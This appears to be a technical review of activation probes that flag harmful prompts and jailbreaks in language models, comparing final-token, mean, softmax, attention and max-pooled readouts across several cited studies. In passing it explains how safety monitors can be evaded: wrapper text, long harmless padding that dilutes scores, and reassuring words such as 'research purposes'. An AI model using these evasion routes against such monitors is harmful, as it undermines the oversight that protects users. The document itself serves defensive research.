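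This explains why Doda's first remedy failed. Taking the highest score over all positions flagged 100% of the jailbreaks in all three models, but also 100% of the XSTest prompts.

### Two hidden Markov models

Doda's second remedy doesn't use the probe's scores. It models the whole sequence of hidden states across the user's text with hidden Markov models. Such a model assumes that a sequence moves between a few unobserved states and that each state produces observations with its own probability distribution. Doda fitted one model to harmful prompts and another to harmless prompts, again using only plain training data. The score for a new prompt takes five steps:

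1. Principal component analysis finds the 64 directions along which hidden states vary most in the training data. The system reduces the hidden state of each token t to its 64 coordinates along these directions, written z(t).
2. Each hidden Markov model has two states. It has learned how likely a prompt is to start in each state, how likely it is to switch between them, and a normal distribution for each of the 64 coordinates in each state.
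3. The harmful-prompt model computes p_harm, the probability density of the full sequence z(1), …, z(T), by adding up the densities over every possible path through its two states. The harmless-prompt model computes p_benign in the same way.
4. The system subtracts the logarithms and divides by the number of tokens: s = [log p_harm − log p_benign] / T.
5. It flags the prompt if s exceeds a threshold. Doda chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the plain training prompts, without using jailbreaks or XSTest.

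Each logarithm is a sum with one term per token, because the density of a sequence is the product of each token's density given the tokens before it. Suppose the harmful-prompt model's terms are higher by 0.5, 2.0 and 1.5 on the first three tokens of a four-token prompt, and lower by 0.8 on the last. The total difference is 3.2, and dividing by the four tokens gives an s of 0.8. If the threshold is 0, the system flags the prompt even though the last token fits the harmless-prompt model better.

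| Model | Wrapped harmful requests flagged | Final-token misses recovered | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.1% | 236 of 250 | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.0% | 106 of 118 | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 97.0% | 310 of 328 | 6.0% |

These results are better than the final-token probe's on both measures in all three models. The 64 principal components contain 11.5% of the missed-jailbreak direction for Llama, 29.2% for Mistral and 33.7% for OLMo3, more than the probe's 64 rows do. That isn't surprising, since principal component analysis selects the directions with the most variation, whether or not they relate to harm.

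It is less clear what the hidden Markov models detect. Dividing by T makes the score an average over tokens, so when a wrapper is much longer than the request, most of its terms come from the wrapper. High recall on such prompts could mean that the wrapper's tokens fit the harmful-prompt model better than the harmless-prompt one. If so, the system would also flag harmless requests in the same wrappers, which Doda didn't test.

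Length is another possible cue, since a wrapped request is usually much longer than an XSTest question. Within each set, Doda found correlations of −0.03 to 0.48 between prompt length and the score's rank. This suggests that the score isn't simply a measure of length, but length could still help to separate one set from the other. Doda lists jailbreaks of controlled length as future work.

Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool rather than a detector ready for use. Doda notes that it still produces false positives and that the two states shouldn't be read as safety mechanisms inside the language model. Doda leaves three topics for later work: attackers who adapt to the detector, a calibrated combination with the final-token probe, and experiments that alter the hidden states to test cause and effect.

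### Recognising harm or familiar wording

Doda's position test assumes that a high score on the embedded request means the probe has detected harm. But the request is also the part of the prompt most like the training data. A probe that had learned only the typical wording of harmful requests would also score it highly, and that score could fall once unfamiliar text followed.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues argue that this is what such probes learn. They withdrew an early version of the paper in November 2025 because of errors in the experimental procedure, released a corrected version the next month and published it in *Findings of ACL* in July 2026. Like Doda, they used last-token states. They trained probes to separate the ordinary instructions in Alpaca from the harmful prompts in BeaverTails, then tested them on more prompts from those two datasets and on AdvBench.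 These are the results for the last layer:

| Model | Accuracy on the training datasets | Accuracy on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6% | 43.4% |

Every AdvBench prompt is harmful, so accuracy on that dataset equals recall. The probes missed more than half of a set of harmful requests that had no wrapper. On the familiar datasets, classifiers that only counted short word sequences did about as well as the probes. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, already reached 94% to 98% accuracy on those datasets. High accuracy on familiar data can therefore come from surface features.

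Wang and colleagues had a language model replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless words that look or sound similar, such as "book" for "bomb", while keeping the grammar the same. The new prompts are harmless, so a probe that detects harm should accept them. Three types of classifier trained on Gemma's hidden states, each 99.0% accurate on data similar to their training data, accepted only about 23% to 30% of the new prompts and flagged the rest. On a version with the instructional phrasing paraphrased, accuracy rose to 82.7% for a linear support vector machine and 90.2% for a small neural network. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned trigger words and patterns of instruction.

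The language models can recognize plainly harmful requests in standard test sets when asked, even where a probe trained on narrow data fails. When Wang and colleagues asked directly whether a prompt was safe, the models correctly classified at least 99.2% of AdvBench, 96.5% of HarmBench and 99.8% of two harmless datasets.

In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing the most predictive words caused an even larger drop, cutting the AUROC of linear probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. Guessing gives 0.5, so the remaining cues must have made the probes usually rank harmless prompts as more harmful than harmful ones. In a pilot study, training on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary made probes much more robust.

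Doda's XSTest results fit this explanation. XSTest prompts are harmless questions that contain alarming words, and the Llama probe gave them the same peak score as harmful requests. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* describes a similar problem in probes that score text as it arrives. These probes often rely on isolated keywords and flag harmless prompts that contain sensitive biological terms.

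But probes can learn more than keywords if their training data make keywords useless. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on both halves of XSTest, which pairs questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" The probes averaged the last eight tokens, so they used slightly more information than a final-token probe. Tsatsos tested them on types of question left out of their training data. Across four base models, the probes' AUROC was between 0.878 and 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier.

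Much of that advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, which contains both toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The probes' AUROC there ranged from 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and 29% to 42% of the harmless ones. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so the false alarms came mainly from harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

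A third possibility is that Doda's probes had partly learned to detect refusal, which Zhao and colleagues found to be the dominant signal at the end of the chat template. A jailbreak that stops the model from refusing would then also lower the probe's score. Doda doesn't report how the models replied to the wrapped prompts, so it's unclear whether they answered most of the requests the probes missed.

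### Testing on datasets outside the training data

Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* gives the broadest evidence on how much the training data matter. It covers 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails or the output of software tools. In ordinary cross-validation, prompts from the same dataset appear in both training and testing. Fomin instead tested on each dataset in turn after training on the others. For a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 on left-out datasets. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

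One reason a probe misses harmful requests is that it can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Of Fomin's 17 datasets (counting two merged sets of password-extraction attacks as one), six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also gives the label. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from its hidden state with 89.1% accuracy. Even on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, the probe's accuracy was 12.5 percentage points lower when the dataset was left out of training.

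Shortcuts of this kind are hard to remove. Fomin found the 16 directions that best identified the dataset and deleted them from the hidden states. Average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. The dataset-identifying directions apparently also carried information the probe needed to detect attacks. None of the seven fixes Fomin tried raised average accuracy by more than 0.7 points. Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the whole gap, because removing 14 features that depended heavily on particular datasets changed the AUROC by only 0.001.

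The studies suggest that training data can matter more than the position a probe reads. The recall figures below all come from probes that read a single state near the end of the prompt. The figures shown for Doda are the lowest across the three models, so the Llama-3.1-8B result is the same or higher.

| Study and training data | Position | Recall on AdvBench | Recall on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
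| Wang and colleagues: Alpaca and BeaverTails | Last token | 41.7% | Not reported |
| Fomin: all datasets except the one tested | End of the request | 90.8% | 42.8% |
| Fomin: all datasets except the one tested | End of the template | 97.7% | 65.0% |
| Doda: SafeSwitch training prompts | End of the prompt | At least 99.2% | At least 96.2% |

Recall on the same kind of plain harmful request ranges from 42% to over 99%, though the comparison is rough because the probes also differ in layer and design. A missing wrapper can't explain the low figures. A low score at the last token is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent there.

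Position still matters in Fomin's results, but the better position varies by dataset. On WildJailbreak, whose test set consists of wrapped prompts, accuracy was 78.6% at the end of the request and 85.7% at the end of the template. On LLMail, which contains attacks hidden in emails, it was 71.4% at the end of the request and 29.1% at the end of the template. Averaged over all datasets, with larger ones counting for more, accuracy was 81.8% at the end of the request and 78.9% at the end of the template.

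Accuracy on WildJailbreak can mislead because 90.5% of its prompts are harmful, so flagging every prompt would be more accurate than either probe. The reported accuracies imply recall of 76% to 87% for the probe at the end of the request and 84% to 95% for the probe at the end of the template. Fomin's training data included jailbreaks from other datasets, so training on some jailbreak wrappers doesn't guarantee high recall on new ones.

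### Training on wrapped prompts

A direct test would be to retrain the final-token probe on wrapped prompts. The closest existing experiment uses HERALD, Mohammad and Bayazıt's detector, which is based on their measurements of how far the last token's state lies along a harm direction at each layer. HERALD summarises these values in seven numbers, such as the value at the last layer and how steadily the values rise, and classifies them with a small neural network. They trained it on WildGuardMix, a dataset that includes jailbreaks, and tested it on eight benchmarks.

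On WildJailbreak, HERALD's F1 score was 95.8% with Llama-3.1-8B, 94.3% with Mistral-7B, 98.4% with OLMo2-7B and 92.1% with Qwen3-8B. Its scores on XSTest were between 90.8% and 95.8%. The last position can therefore hold enough information to classify most wrapped prompts when the detector was trained on similar prompts, which suggests that wrappers don't generally keep the evidence from reaching the last token.

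However, this result doesn't show that the detector recognises harm. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), WildGuardMix derives from WildJailbreak, so the test wrappers may have been familiar to the detector. A linear classifier on the embedding layer, before the model has combined information across tokens, scored between 79.4% and 94.2% on WildJailbreak, which suggests that detection relies largely on surface cues. Mohammad and Bayazıt report F1 scores without separate recall and false positive rates for wrapped prompts.

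A high score on WildJailbreak doesn't always show that a probe can detect jailbreaks. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) report 98.5% recall on the dataset for a last-token probe on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained and tested the probe only on the dataset's plain prompts, because they wanted to classify the intent of a request, not detect jailbreaks.

A decisive experiment would put harmful and harmless requests in the same wrappers, train one probe on the final token and another on the last token of the embedded request, and test both on wrappers that neither had seen. The main possible results would point to different causes:

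| Result with new wrappers | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The final-token probe flags harmful requests and accepts harmless ones | The last position keeps the information, and Doda's probes missed it because of their training data |
| The final-token probe flags both | The probe has learned to detect wrappers |
| Only the probe on the request separates the two | The information is present at the request but is hard to read at the last position |
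| Neither probe separates the two | Moving the readout to the request is not enough |

The harmless requests should include some with alarming words, as in XSTest, because otherwise the probes could succeed by learning keywords. The word replacement that Wang and colleagues used would also be a useful check. If the score on an embedded request stays near 1 after "book" replaces "bomb", the probe is responding to the phrasing around the dangerous word rather than to the danger.

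WildJailbreak already provides suitable training data, with 82,728 wrapped harmful prompts and 78,710 wrapped harmless ones, according to *Test-Time Safety Alignment*. In the test set, however, the harmless prompts average 191 tokens and the harmful ones 142, so a probe could use length as a cue. Putting both kinds of request in the same templates, as Doda did with harmful requests alone, would largely remove that difference.

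## Averaging over tokens with fixed or learned weights

In the missed jailbreaks where Doda could locate the harmful request, tokens within the request scored high and the last token scored low. Averaging over the whole prompt brings those tokens back into the result, along with all the harmless text around them. Every readout of this kind computes

s = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_T s_T

where s_t is the score of token t and the weights a_t are positive and add up to one. The readouts differ in how they set the weights. Since s is an average, it can never exceed the highest token score.

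### Three formulas for the weights

Mean pooling gives each of the T tokens the weight 1/T, whatever the token contains:

s = (s₁ + … + s_T) / T

Softmax pooling gives more weight to tokens with higher scores:

a_t = e^(s_t/φ) / [e^(s₁/φ) + … + e^(s_T/φ)]

The designer chooses the temperature φ, a positive number, so softmax pooling has no more learned parameters than mean pooling. Suppose three tokens score 6, 0 and 0, so their mean is 2. The pooled score is 2.1 at a temperature of 100, 3.7 at 5 and 5.97 at 1. It is close to the mean at high temperatures and close to the maximum at low ones. McKenzie and colleagues, who believe they were the first to use softmax pooling in activation probes, set φ to 5.

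Attention pooling uses two learned vectors. The query q determines how much weight a token gets, and the value vector v determines its score:

a_t = e^(q·h_t) / [e^(q·h₁) + … + e^(q·h_T)]

s = a₁(v·h₁) + … + a_T(v·h_T) + b

Attention pooling becomes mean pooling when q is zero, because every exponent is then zero and every weight is 1/T. It becomes softmax pooling when q equals v/φ. It can also give a high weight to a token with a low score. The probe uses the same query for every prompt, whereas the attention inside a language model computes a new query at every position.

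A probe can also sum the outputs of several attention heads, each with its own query and value vector. One head could then give more weight to words that name a target, and another to requests for instructions. Kramár and colleagues first pass every hidden state through a small neural network that all the heads share.

### Attention without a sense of position

None of these formulas uses a token's position, so shuffling a prompt's hidden states would not change the result. An attention probe can favour the last token only if the query matches something distinctive in that token's hidden state. This is feasible at the end of a chat template, but in raw text the last token's hidden state may not be distinctive.

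In *attention probes* (2025), a post from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, Shabalin and Belrose account for token position by adding m × t to the match score q·h_t, where t is the token's position and m is a number that each head learns. When two neighbouring tokens match the query equally well, the later one gets e^m times the weight of the earlier one. As m grows, the head approaches a final-token probe.

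The effect of m depends heavily on prompt length. With m = 0.01, the last token of a 100-token prompt gets about 2.7 times the weight of an equally good match at the start. In a 2,000-token prompt, the ratio is about 480 million. A mild bias toward later tokens, learned on short prompts, could therefore make the readout miss a harmful request at the start of a long one.

### How harmless text dilutes a harmful score

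Suppose a prompt has 40 harmful tokens that each score +6, while all its other tokens score −2. The probe flags the prompt if the pooled score is above zero. In a 60-token prompt, the mean is

(40 × 6 − 20 × 2) / 60 = +3.3

and the probe flags it. In a 2,000-token prompt with the same 40 harmful tokens, the mean is

(40 × 6 − 1,960 × 2) / 2,000 = −1.84

and the probe misses it. The mean reaches zero at 160 tokens, so 120 tokens of harmless text are enough to hide the request. The probe still scores each harmful token correctly.

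A lower threshold would help only if harmless prompts all had nearly the same mean. In this example a wholly harmless prompt has a mean of −2, so a threshold of −1.9 would separate it from the 2,000-token harmful one. But if the means of harmless prompts vary around −2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, that threshold flags 42% of them.

Attention pooling can suffer from dilution too. McKenzie and colleagues wrote test prompts by hand to look for weaknesses in their attention probe, and found that a high-stakes request could get a lower score when it was paired with a low-stakes one. One of their examples asks for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street.

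### The weight that a harmful passage needs

If the harmful tokens together have a share p of the weight, the pooled score is 6p − 2(1 − p), or 8p − 2. This is positive only if p is above one quarter. Suppose the query's match score is higher by g for every harmful token than for every other token. The harmful share is then

p = 40e^g / (40e^g + T − 40)

and it exceeds one quarter when g is greater than ln[(T − 40)/120].

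| Prompt length in tokens | Harmful share with equal weights | Mean score | Gap g that attention needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 66.7% | +3.33 | None |
| 160 | 25% | 0 | Just above 0 |
| 2,000 | 2% | −1.84 | 2.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.04% | −2.00 | 6.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004% | −2.00 | 9.0 |

For long prompts, the required gap grows only with the logarithm of the length, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase. A query can produce a gap of 9 if the harmful tokens differ clearly enough from the rest.

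But the calculation assumes that no harmless token matches the query well. If 1% of the harmless tokens match it as well as the harmful ones do, a million-token prompt has about 10,000 such tokens and only 40 harmful ones. The harmful share then cannot exceed 0.4%, however large the gap. In this example, attention works only if at most about 120 other tokens match equally well. Longer prompts therefore require a more selective query as well as a larger gap.

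Softmax pooling is less flexible because the scores determine the gap. The harmful tokens score 8 more than the others, so the gap is 8/φ, where φ is the temperature. At McKenzie and colleagues' temperature of 5, the gap is 1.6, which is enough for prompts of up to about 630 tokens. A 2,000-token prompt needs a temperature below 2.9, and a million-token prompt needs one below 0.89.

Such a low temperature suits the longest prompts, but it causes false alarms on shorter ones by letting a single token decide the result. For example, a harmless 2,000-token prompt might have one stray token that scores +6 while the rest score −2. At a temperature of 2.5, its pooled score is −1.9, so the probe correctly accepts it. At 0.8, its pooled score is +5.3, so the probe wrongly flags it. Attention pooling can avoid this if the stray token doesn't match the query.

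On short training prompts, learning the necessary gap reduces an attention probe's loss only slightly. On the 60-token prompt above, equal weights already give a score of +3.3 and a cross-entropy penalty of 0.035. Putting all the weight on the harmful tokens would reduce the penalty to 0.002, so training may stop well before the gap is large enough for long prompts. This fits the results of Kramár and colleagues, whose mean and attention probes missed most attacks in very long prompts after training on short ones.

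### When averaging is the right choice

Dilution is a problem when the evidence of harm is concentrated in a small part of the prompt, but averaging helps when the evidence is spread throughout. For example, a user may ask a series of questions about a person's routine that each seem innocuous, or establish early on that a later question about medication concerns someone else's drink. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the mean, softmax and attention readouts probably did best in their study because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on context from all its tokens.

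Averaging also reduces noise. Suppose tokens in harmful conversations score +0.5 on average and tokens in harmless ones score −0.5, with random variation around each mean that has a standard deviation of 3. A single token falls on the correct side of zero 57% of the time. An average of 100 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.3 and falls on the correct side 95% of the time. This assumes the variation is independent from token to token, but neighbouring hidden states share much of their context, so the real gain is smaller.

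A small training set is another reason to prefer the mean. When McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on different amounts of data, the mean probe did best on the smaller training sets, and the softmax and attention probes overtook it only with enough examples. The mean probe only has to learn which direction in the hidden states indicates harm, while an attention probe must also learn how much weight to give each token, using labels that apply to whole prompts.

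### The first attention probes

Attention pooling entered this field as a baseline for judging probes on sparse autoencoder features. Sparse autoencoders are networks that translate a hidden state into a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Bricken and colleagues had reported that probes on these features did slightly better than probes on hidden states when both used the highest value of each feature or coordinate over the prompt. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argued that taking the highest value of each coordinate made the hidden-state probe a weak baseline, because individual coordinates are unlikely to have meanings of their own. They built a single-head attention probe as a fairer baseline.

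Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder features with baseline probes on classification tasks, using Google's open model Gemma-2-9B. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, the sparse autoencoder probes outperformed the baseline on 2.2% of the datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the sparse autoencoder probes pooled over the whole prompt and the baseline still read one token. It fell to 8.7% when the researchers used validation data to choose between pooled and last-token versions of both kinds of probe, with attention pooling available to the baseline. Much of the apparent advantage of sparse autoencoders had therefore come from reading more tokens.

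Their results for individual datasets show that neither the last token nor attention pooling was always better. These are some of the larger differences in AUROC:

| Task | Last token | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text hate speech? | 0.722 | 0.812 |
| Is the place in Manhattan? | 0.780 | 0.872 |
| Does the tweet express happiness? | 0.787 | 0.851 |
| Is the person a politician? | 0.981 | 0.954 |
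| Is the person a singer? | 0.959 | 0.928 |

Attention pooling improved AUROC by 0.09 on hate speech detection, the closest of these tasks to detecting unsafe prompts. But none of the tasks involves a harmful request inside a long harmless text.

EleutherAI's post compared readouts on two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, using two collections of datasets. The mean usually beat the last token on the first collection, which includes jailbreak classification along with topics such as banking questions and product reviews. On the second, which comes from earlier research on what individual neurons represent, the last token usually did better.

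A probe with eight attention heads mostly beat the mean on the first collection, while a probe with one head gave mixed results. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. On the second collection, even one head beat the mean, but eight heads were not clearly better than the final token. This is surprising because an attention head with a large enough m becomes a final-token probe. Training evidently didn't always find that solution, or found another that worked less well on new data. The post concludes that attention probes are mostly comparable to the better of the two simpler readouts for each dataset. An attention probe could still be useful to a developer who doesn't know in advance which of the two is better.

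The training algorithm also affected the comparison. Mean probes did better with L-BFGS, which suits small, smooth problems, than with AdamW, the usual method for neural networks. The eight-head probe, trained with AdamW, always beat mean probes trained with AdamW and usually beat those trained with L-BFGS. Training every readout the same way can therefore make attention pooling look better than it is.

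### What learned weights cost

On one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, a single-head attention probe has 16,385 parameters, about twice as many as a mean probe. Both are tiny compared with the model, but the attention probe is harder to train. A mean probe is a logistic regression on averaged hidden states. With the usual penalty on large weights, it has one best solution, which training can reach from any starting point. In an attention probe, the best query vector depends on the value vector and vice versa, so different starting points can lead to different probes.

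EleutherAI's probes start with a query of zero, so training begins from mean pooling. The rate at which the pooled score changes with the query is

∂s/∂q = a₁(s₁ − s)h₁ + … + a_T(s_T − s)h_T

where s_t is the token's score v·h_t + b. For a harmful prompt, training tries to raise s, which shifts weight to tokens that score above the current average. For a harmless prompt it tries to lower s, which shifts weight to tokens that score below it. The query can thus learn to pick out reassuring words as well as alarming ones. In a long prompt, the weights of a few harmful tokens are close to zero at the start, so those tokens contribute little to what the query learns.

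In one example from McKenzie and colleagues, a prompt mentioned a signal jammer. Their probe gave "jammer" a high score but gave the most weight to "research" and "purposes", so it classified the prompt as low-stakes. In another example, "money" and "launder" had both high scores and high weights, and the probe classified the prompt correctly. If a learned query gives high weight to reassuring words, a user may be able to lower the prompt's overall score by adding them.

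Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe on prompts of up to a million tokens. The prompts' hidden states didn't fit in accelerator memory, so the system had to keep moving data in and out, and training took 22 times the resources needed for short prompts. The probe then handled long prompts well, so the readout itself was capable of the task.

Because results vary between training runs, Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the run that did best on validation data. This lowered their weighted test error by an average of 0.008 compared with the run of median validation loss, although the gain was 0.003 or less for half of the designs. The difference between the best design and the mean-pooled linear probe was much larger, with median runs that had errors of 0.025 and 0.064 respectively. Repeated training also didn't let developers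 reliably identify the best run, since the one that did best on the test data was often much better than the one selected by validation.

### Weighting tokens and layers together

The probes so far read one layer and decide how to weigh its tokens. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, apply the same idea to all layers. Their classifier first combines the tokens within each layer into one vector, then combines the layer vectors into a single vector, and finally applies a linear classifier. They tested three ways of combining vectors, each time using the same one for tokens and for layers:

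- Direct pooling takes the mean or the coordinate-wise maximum, whichever does better on validation data.
- The scoring gate computes tanh(w·h) for each vector h, turns these values into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average. It is a form of attention pooling with about 100,000 parameters in total.
- Multi-head self-attention first lets every vector draw on all the others, as in a layer of a language model, and then takes a mean or maximum. It has about 35 million parameters.

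The safety tests used WildGuardMix and ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, some of them toxic or written as jailbreaks. These are the F1 scores:

| Test | Direct pooling | Scoring gate | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.5% | 80.5% | 84.5% |
| ToxicChat, GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4% | 79.2% | 86.2% |
| ToxicChat, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.2% | 80.9% | 83.8% |
| WildGuardMix, Llama-3.2-3B | 82.8% | 86.0% | 88.6% |
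| ToxicChat after training on WildGuardMix, Llama-3.2-3B | 53.3% | 64.8% | 72.9% |

The order is the same in every row, and the differences are largest when the training and test data come from different datasets. WildGuard, a separate safety model with 7 billion parameters, scored 88.9% on WildGuardMix and 70.8% on ToxicChat. The MULI classifier can be compared indirectly with the final token, because it uses the model's raw scores for the first output token, which come from the last prompt position. With Llama-3.2-3B on WildGuardMix, MULI scored 83.8%, slightly above direct pooling and below the scoring gate.

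These results favour learned weights, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from weighting tokens. The scoring gate weights both tokens and layers, and Meyoyan and Del Corro don't test the two separately. Self-attention changes the vectors before pooling them and has about 350 times as many parameters as the gate. Meyoyan and Del Corro report F1 scores but not recall at low false positive rates.

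The gate's selectivity is also limited. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, two tokens' scores can differ by at most 2, so no token can get more than e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. In the dilution example, this ratio is enough for prompts of up to about 926 tokens. For the same reason, no single layer of Llama-3.2-3B can get more than 21% of the weight among the 29 layer vectors. Meyoyan and Del Corro observe that no layer dominates the classifier's decisions, but the formula would have prevented any layer from doing so.

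On WildGuardMix, learned weights made the results vary more between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points for the gate and 0.06 for direct pooling. On ToxicChat, both methods were very sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The area under their precision-recall curves ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9 across about 100 training configurations. Self-attention varied less, from about 0.75 to 0.90.

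### A mean-pooled detector that uses every layer

Equal token weights can still support an accurate detector. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, built one called SIREN, which puts its learned selection into coordinates and layers. It works in four steps:

1. At each layer, SIREN averages the hidden states and the internal values of the MLP over all tokens.
2. A linear probe for each layer learns to classify these averages, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. SIREN keeps only the coordinates with the largest weights, which Jiao and colleagues call safety neurons.
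3. SIREN multiplies each layer's selected values by a number between 0 and 1. The layer whose probe had the highest F1 score on validation data gets 1, and the layer with the lowest gets 0.
4. It joins the values from all layers into one vector and classifies it with a small neural network.

Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with guard models, which are language models that developers have fine-tuned to classify harmful text. For each comparison they trained SIREN on the general-purpose model from which the guard model had been made. They used seven datasets of prompts and replies and report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes:

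| Underlying model | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3% | 77.0% |

Part of this lead may be because SIREN was trained on the training portions of the same seven datasets. On WildGuardMix, the Qwen guard models beat it at both sizes. But SIREN also beat the guard models on a set of reasoning traces it hadn't been trained on, by an average of 11.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter pair.

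Jiao and colleagues didn't test a last-token or attention version, so their results give little evidence about how mean pooling compares with other readouts. On Qwen3-4B, the best probe on a single layer's averages reached about 79%, below the guard model. Combining layers added about 8 points. Averaging evidently kept enough information for these datasets, but SIREN's gain over the guard model came from combining the averages across layers.

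SIREN can also classify text while a model is still generating it, by averaging over the tokens so far. In a test on harmful reasoning traces, it detected more than Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model built for this purpose, at the end of the harmful passage and at later points up to 256 tokens beyond it. The test included only harmful traces, so it did not measure false positives.

A running average can react slowly after a long harmless opening. With the token scores from the dilution example, if a prompt opens with 1,200 harmless tokens, a linear probe's average rises above zero only after more than 400 harmful ones.

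## Scoring every token and raising an alarm on the highest scores

When 400 harmful tokens follow 1,200 harmless ones, a running average of the token scores can miss the harmful text, while a probe that uses the highest token score can flag it at the first harmful token. In the dilution example, the maximum score is +6 for both a 60-token prompt and a million-token prompt.

Text placed after a harmful request cannot lower the maximum score, because it cannot change the hidden states before it. A role-play opening placed before the request could still lower the maximum, because it can change the hidden states of the request itself.

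Because of the same property, later harmless text cannot cancel a false alarm. Each harmless token is also another chance for the probe's score to cross the threshold by mistake.

### How false alarms grow with length

Suppose each harmless token wrongly scores above the threshold with probability p, independently of the others. A harmless prompt of T tokens passes only if every token stays below the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm is

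1 − (1 − p)^T

If p is 1 in 10,000, the probe flags 2% of 200-token prompts, 18% of 2,000-token prompts and almost every 100,000-token prompt. For the probe to flag only 1% of 100,000-token prompts, p would have to be about 1 in 10 million.

Neighbouring hidden states share context, so wrong scores tend to come in runs. If a run lasts 20 tokens on average, there are a twentieth as many runs as wrong scores, so fewer prompts contain a wrong score than if each occurred separately. Wrong scores may also be concentrated in certain prompts, such as those about microbiology. The table compares these cases, with one harmless token in 10,000 scoring above the threshold overall in each column.

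| Prompt length | Independent tokens | Runs of 20 tokens | All in one prompt out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.0% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 2,000 | 18.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 39% | 2.0% |

If errors come in runs of consecutive tokens, the share of prompts flagged grows more slowly with length, but at a million tokens the probe would still flag over 99% of prompts. If errors are concentrated in certain prompts, the share flagged can't rise above the share of prompts that are prone to errors, but the probe then flags the people who write such prompts almost every time. That share can also be very high. For example, Doda's max pooling flagged all the XSTest prompts.

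A designer can avoid modeling these correlations by calibrating on whole texts. Guan and colleagues set their threshold from the highest score in each safe calibration text, and these maxima already reflect any runs and clusters. Their data split left only 28 safe texts for calibration. Each text is 3.6% of the sample, so the sample is too small to establish a 1% false positive rate.

The right threshold for the highest token score depends on the length of the calibration texts. If token errors are independent, a threshold that flags 1% of 200-token prompts will flag 9.6% of 2,000-token prompts and 99.3% of 100,000-token prompts.

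A session's subject matter can affect the false-alarm rate more than its length does. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) calibrated a probe on sessions in which AI agents carry out computing tasks, setting the threshold to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. The probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, the longest of which had about a million tokens.

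### Smoothing before taking the maximum

A common compromise is to average the scores over each short stretch of text and take the highest average. This reduces the effect of a single stray high score, and harmless text elsewhere in the prompt doesn't lower the result.

The exponential moving average (EMA) keeps one running value m and updates it at every token:

m_t = α s_t + (1 − α) m_(t−1), starting from m_0 = 0

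The prompt's score is the highest m_t. A larger α gives more weight to the latest token. Cunningham and colleagues set α to 0.5 in their work on representation re-use and applied the formula to sigmoid values, which lie between 0 and 1. If the running value is near 0, one token can raise it to at most 0.5, two in a row to 0.75 and three to 0.875.

The maximum of rolling means gives equal weight to the last M tokens:

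r_t = (s_(t−M+1) + … + s_t) / M

The prompt's score is the highest r_t. If the noise in the token scores is independent, an EMA reduces it as much as averaging over a window of 2/α − 1 tokens does. An α of 0.5 matches a window of 3 tokens, and an α of 0.1 matches one of 19.

Kramár and colleagues combined rolling windows with attention pooling. As in their attention probe, a small neural network turns each hidden state into a vector y_t, which gives the token a score s_t = v·y_t and a weight a_t = e^(q·y_t). The rolling-means attention probe then takes the weighted average in each window:

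r_t = (a_(t−M+1) s_(t−M+1) + … + a_t s_t) / (a_(t−M+1) + … + a_t)

The method again uses the highest r_t. Kramár and colleagues use 10-token windows and 10 attention heads by default. Tokens outside a window don't affect its average, so a million-token prompt dilutes the average no more than a short one does.

Their other design, MultiMax, has no window. Each of its H heads has its own value vector, and the probe adds up the heads' highest scores:

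s = max over t of (v₁·y_t) + … + max over t of (v_H·y_t)

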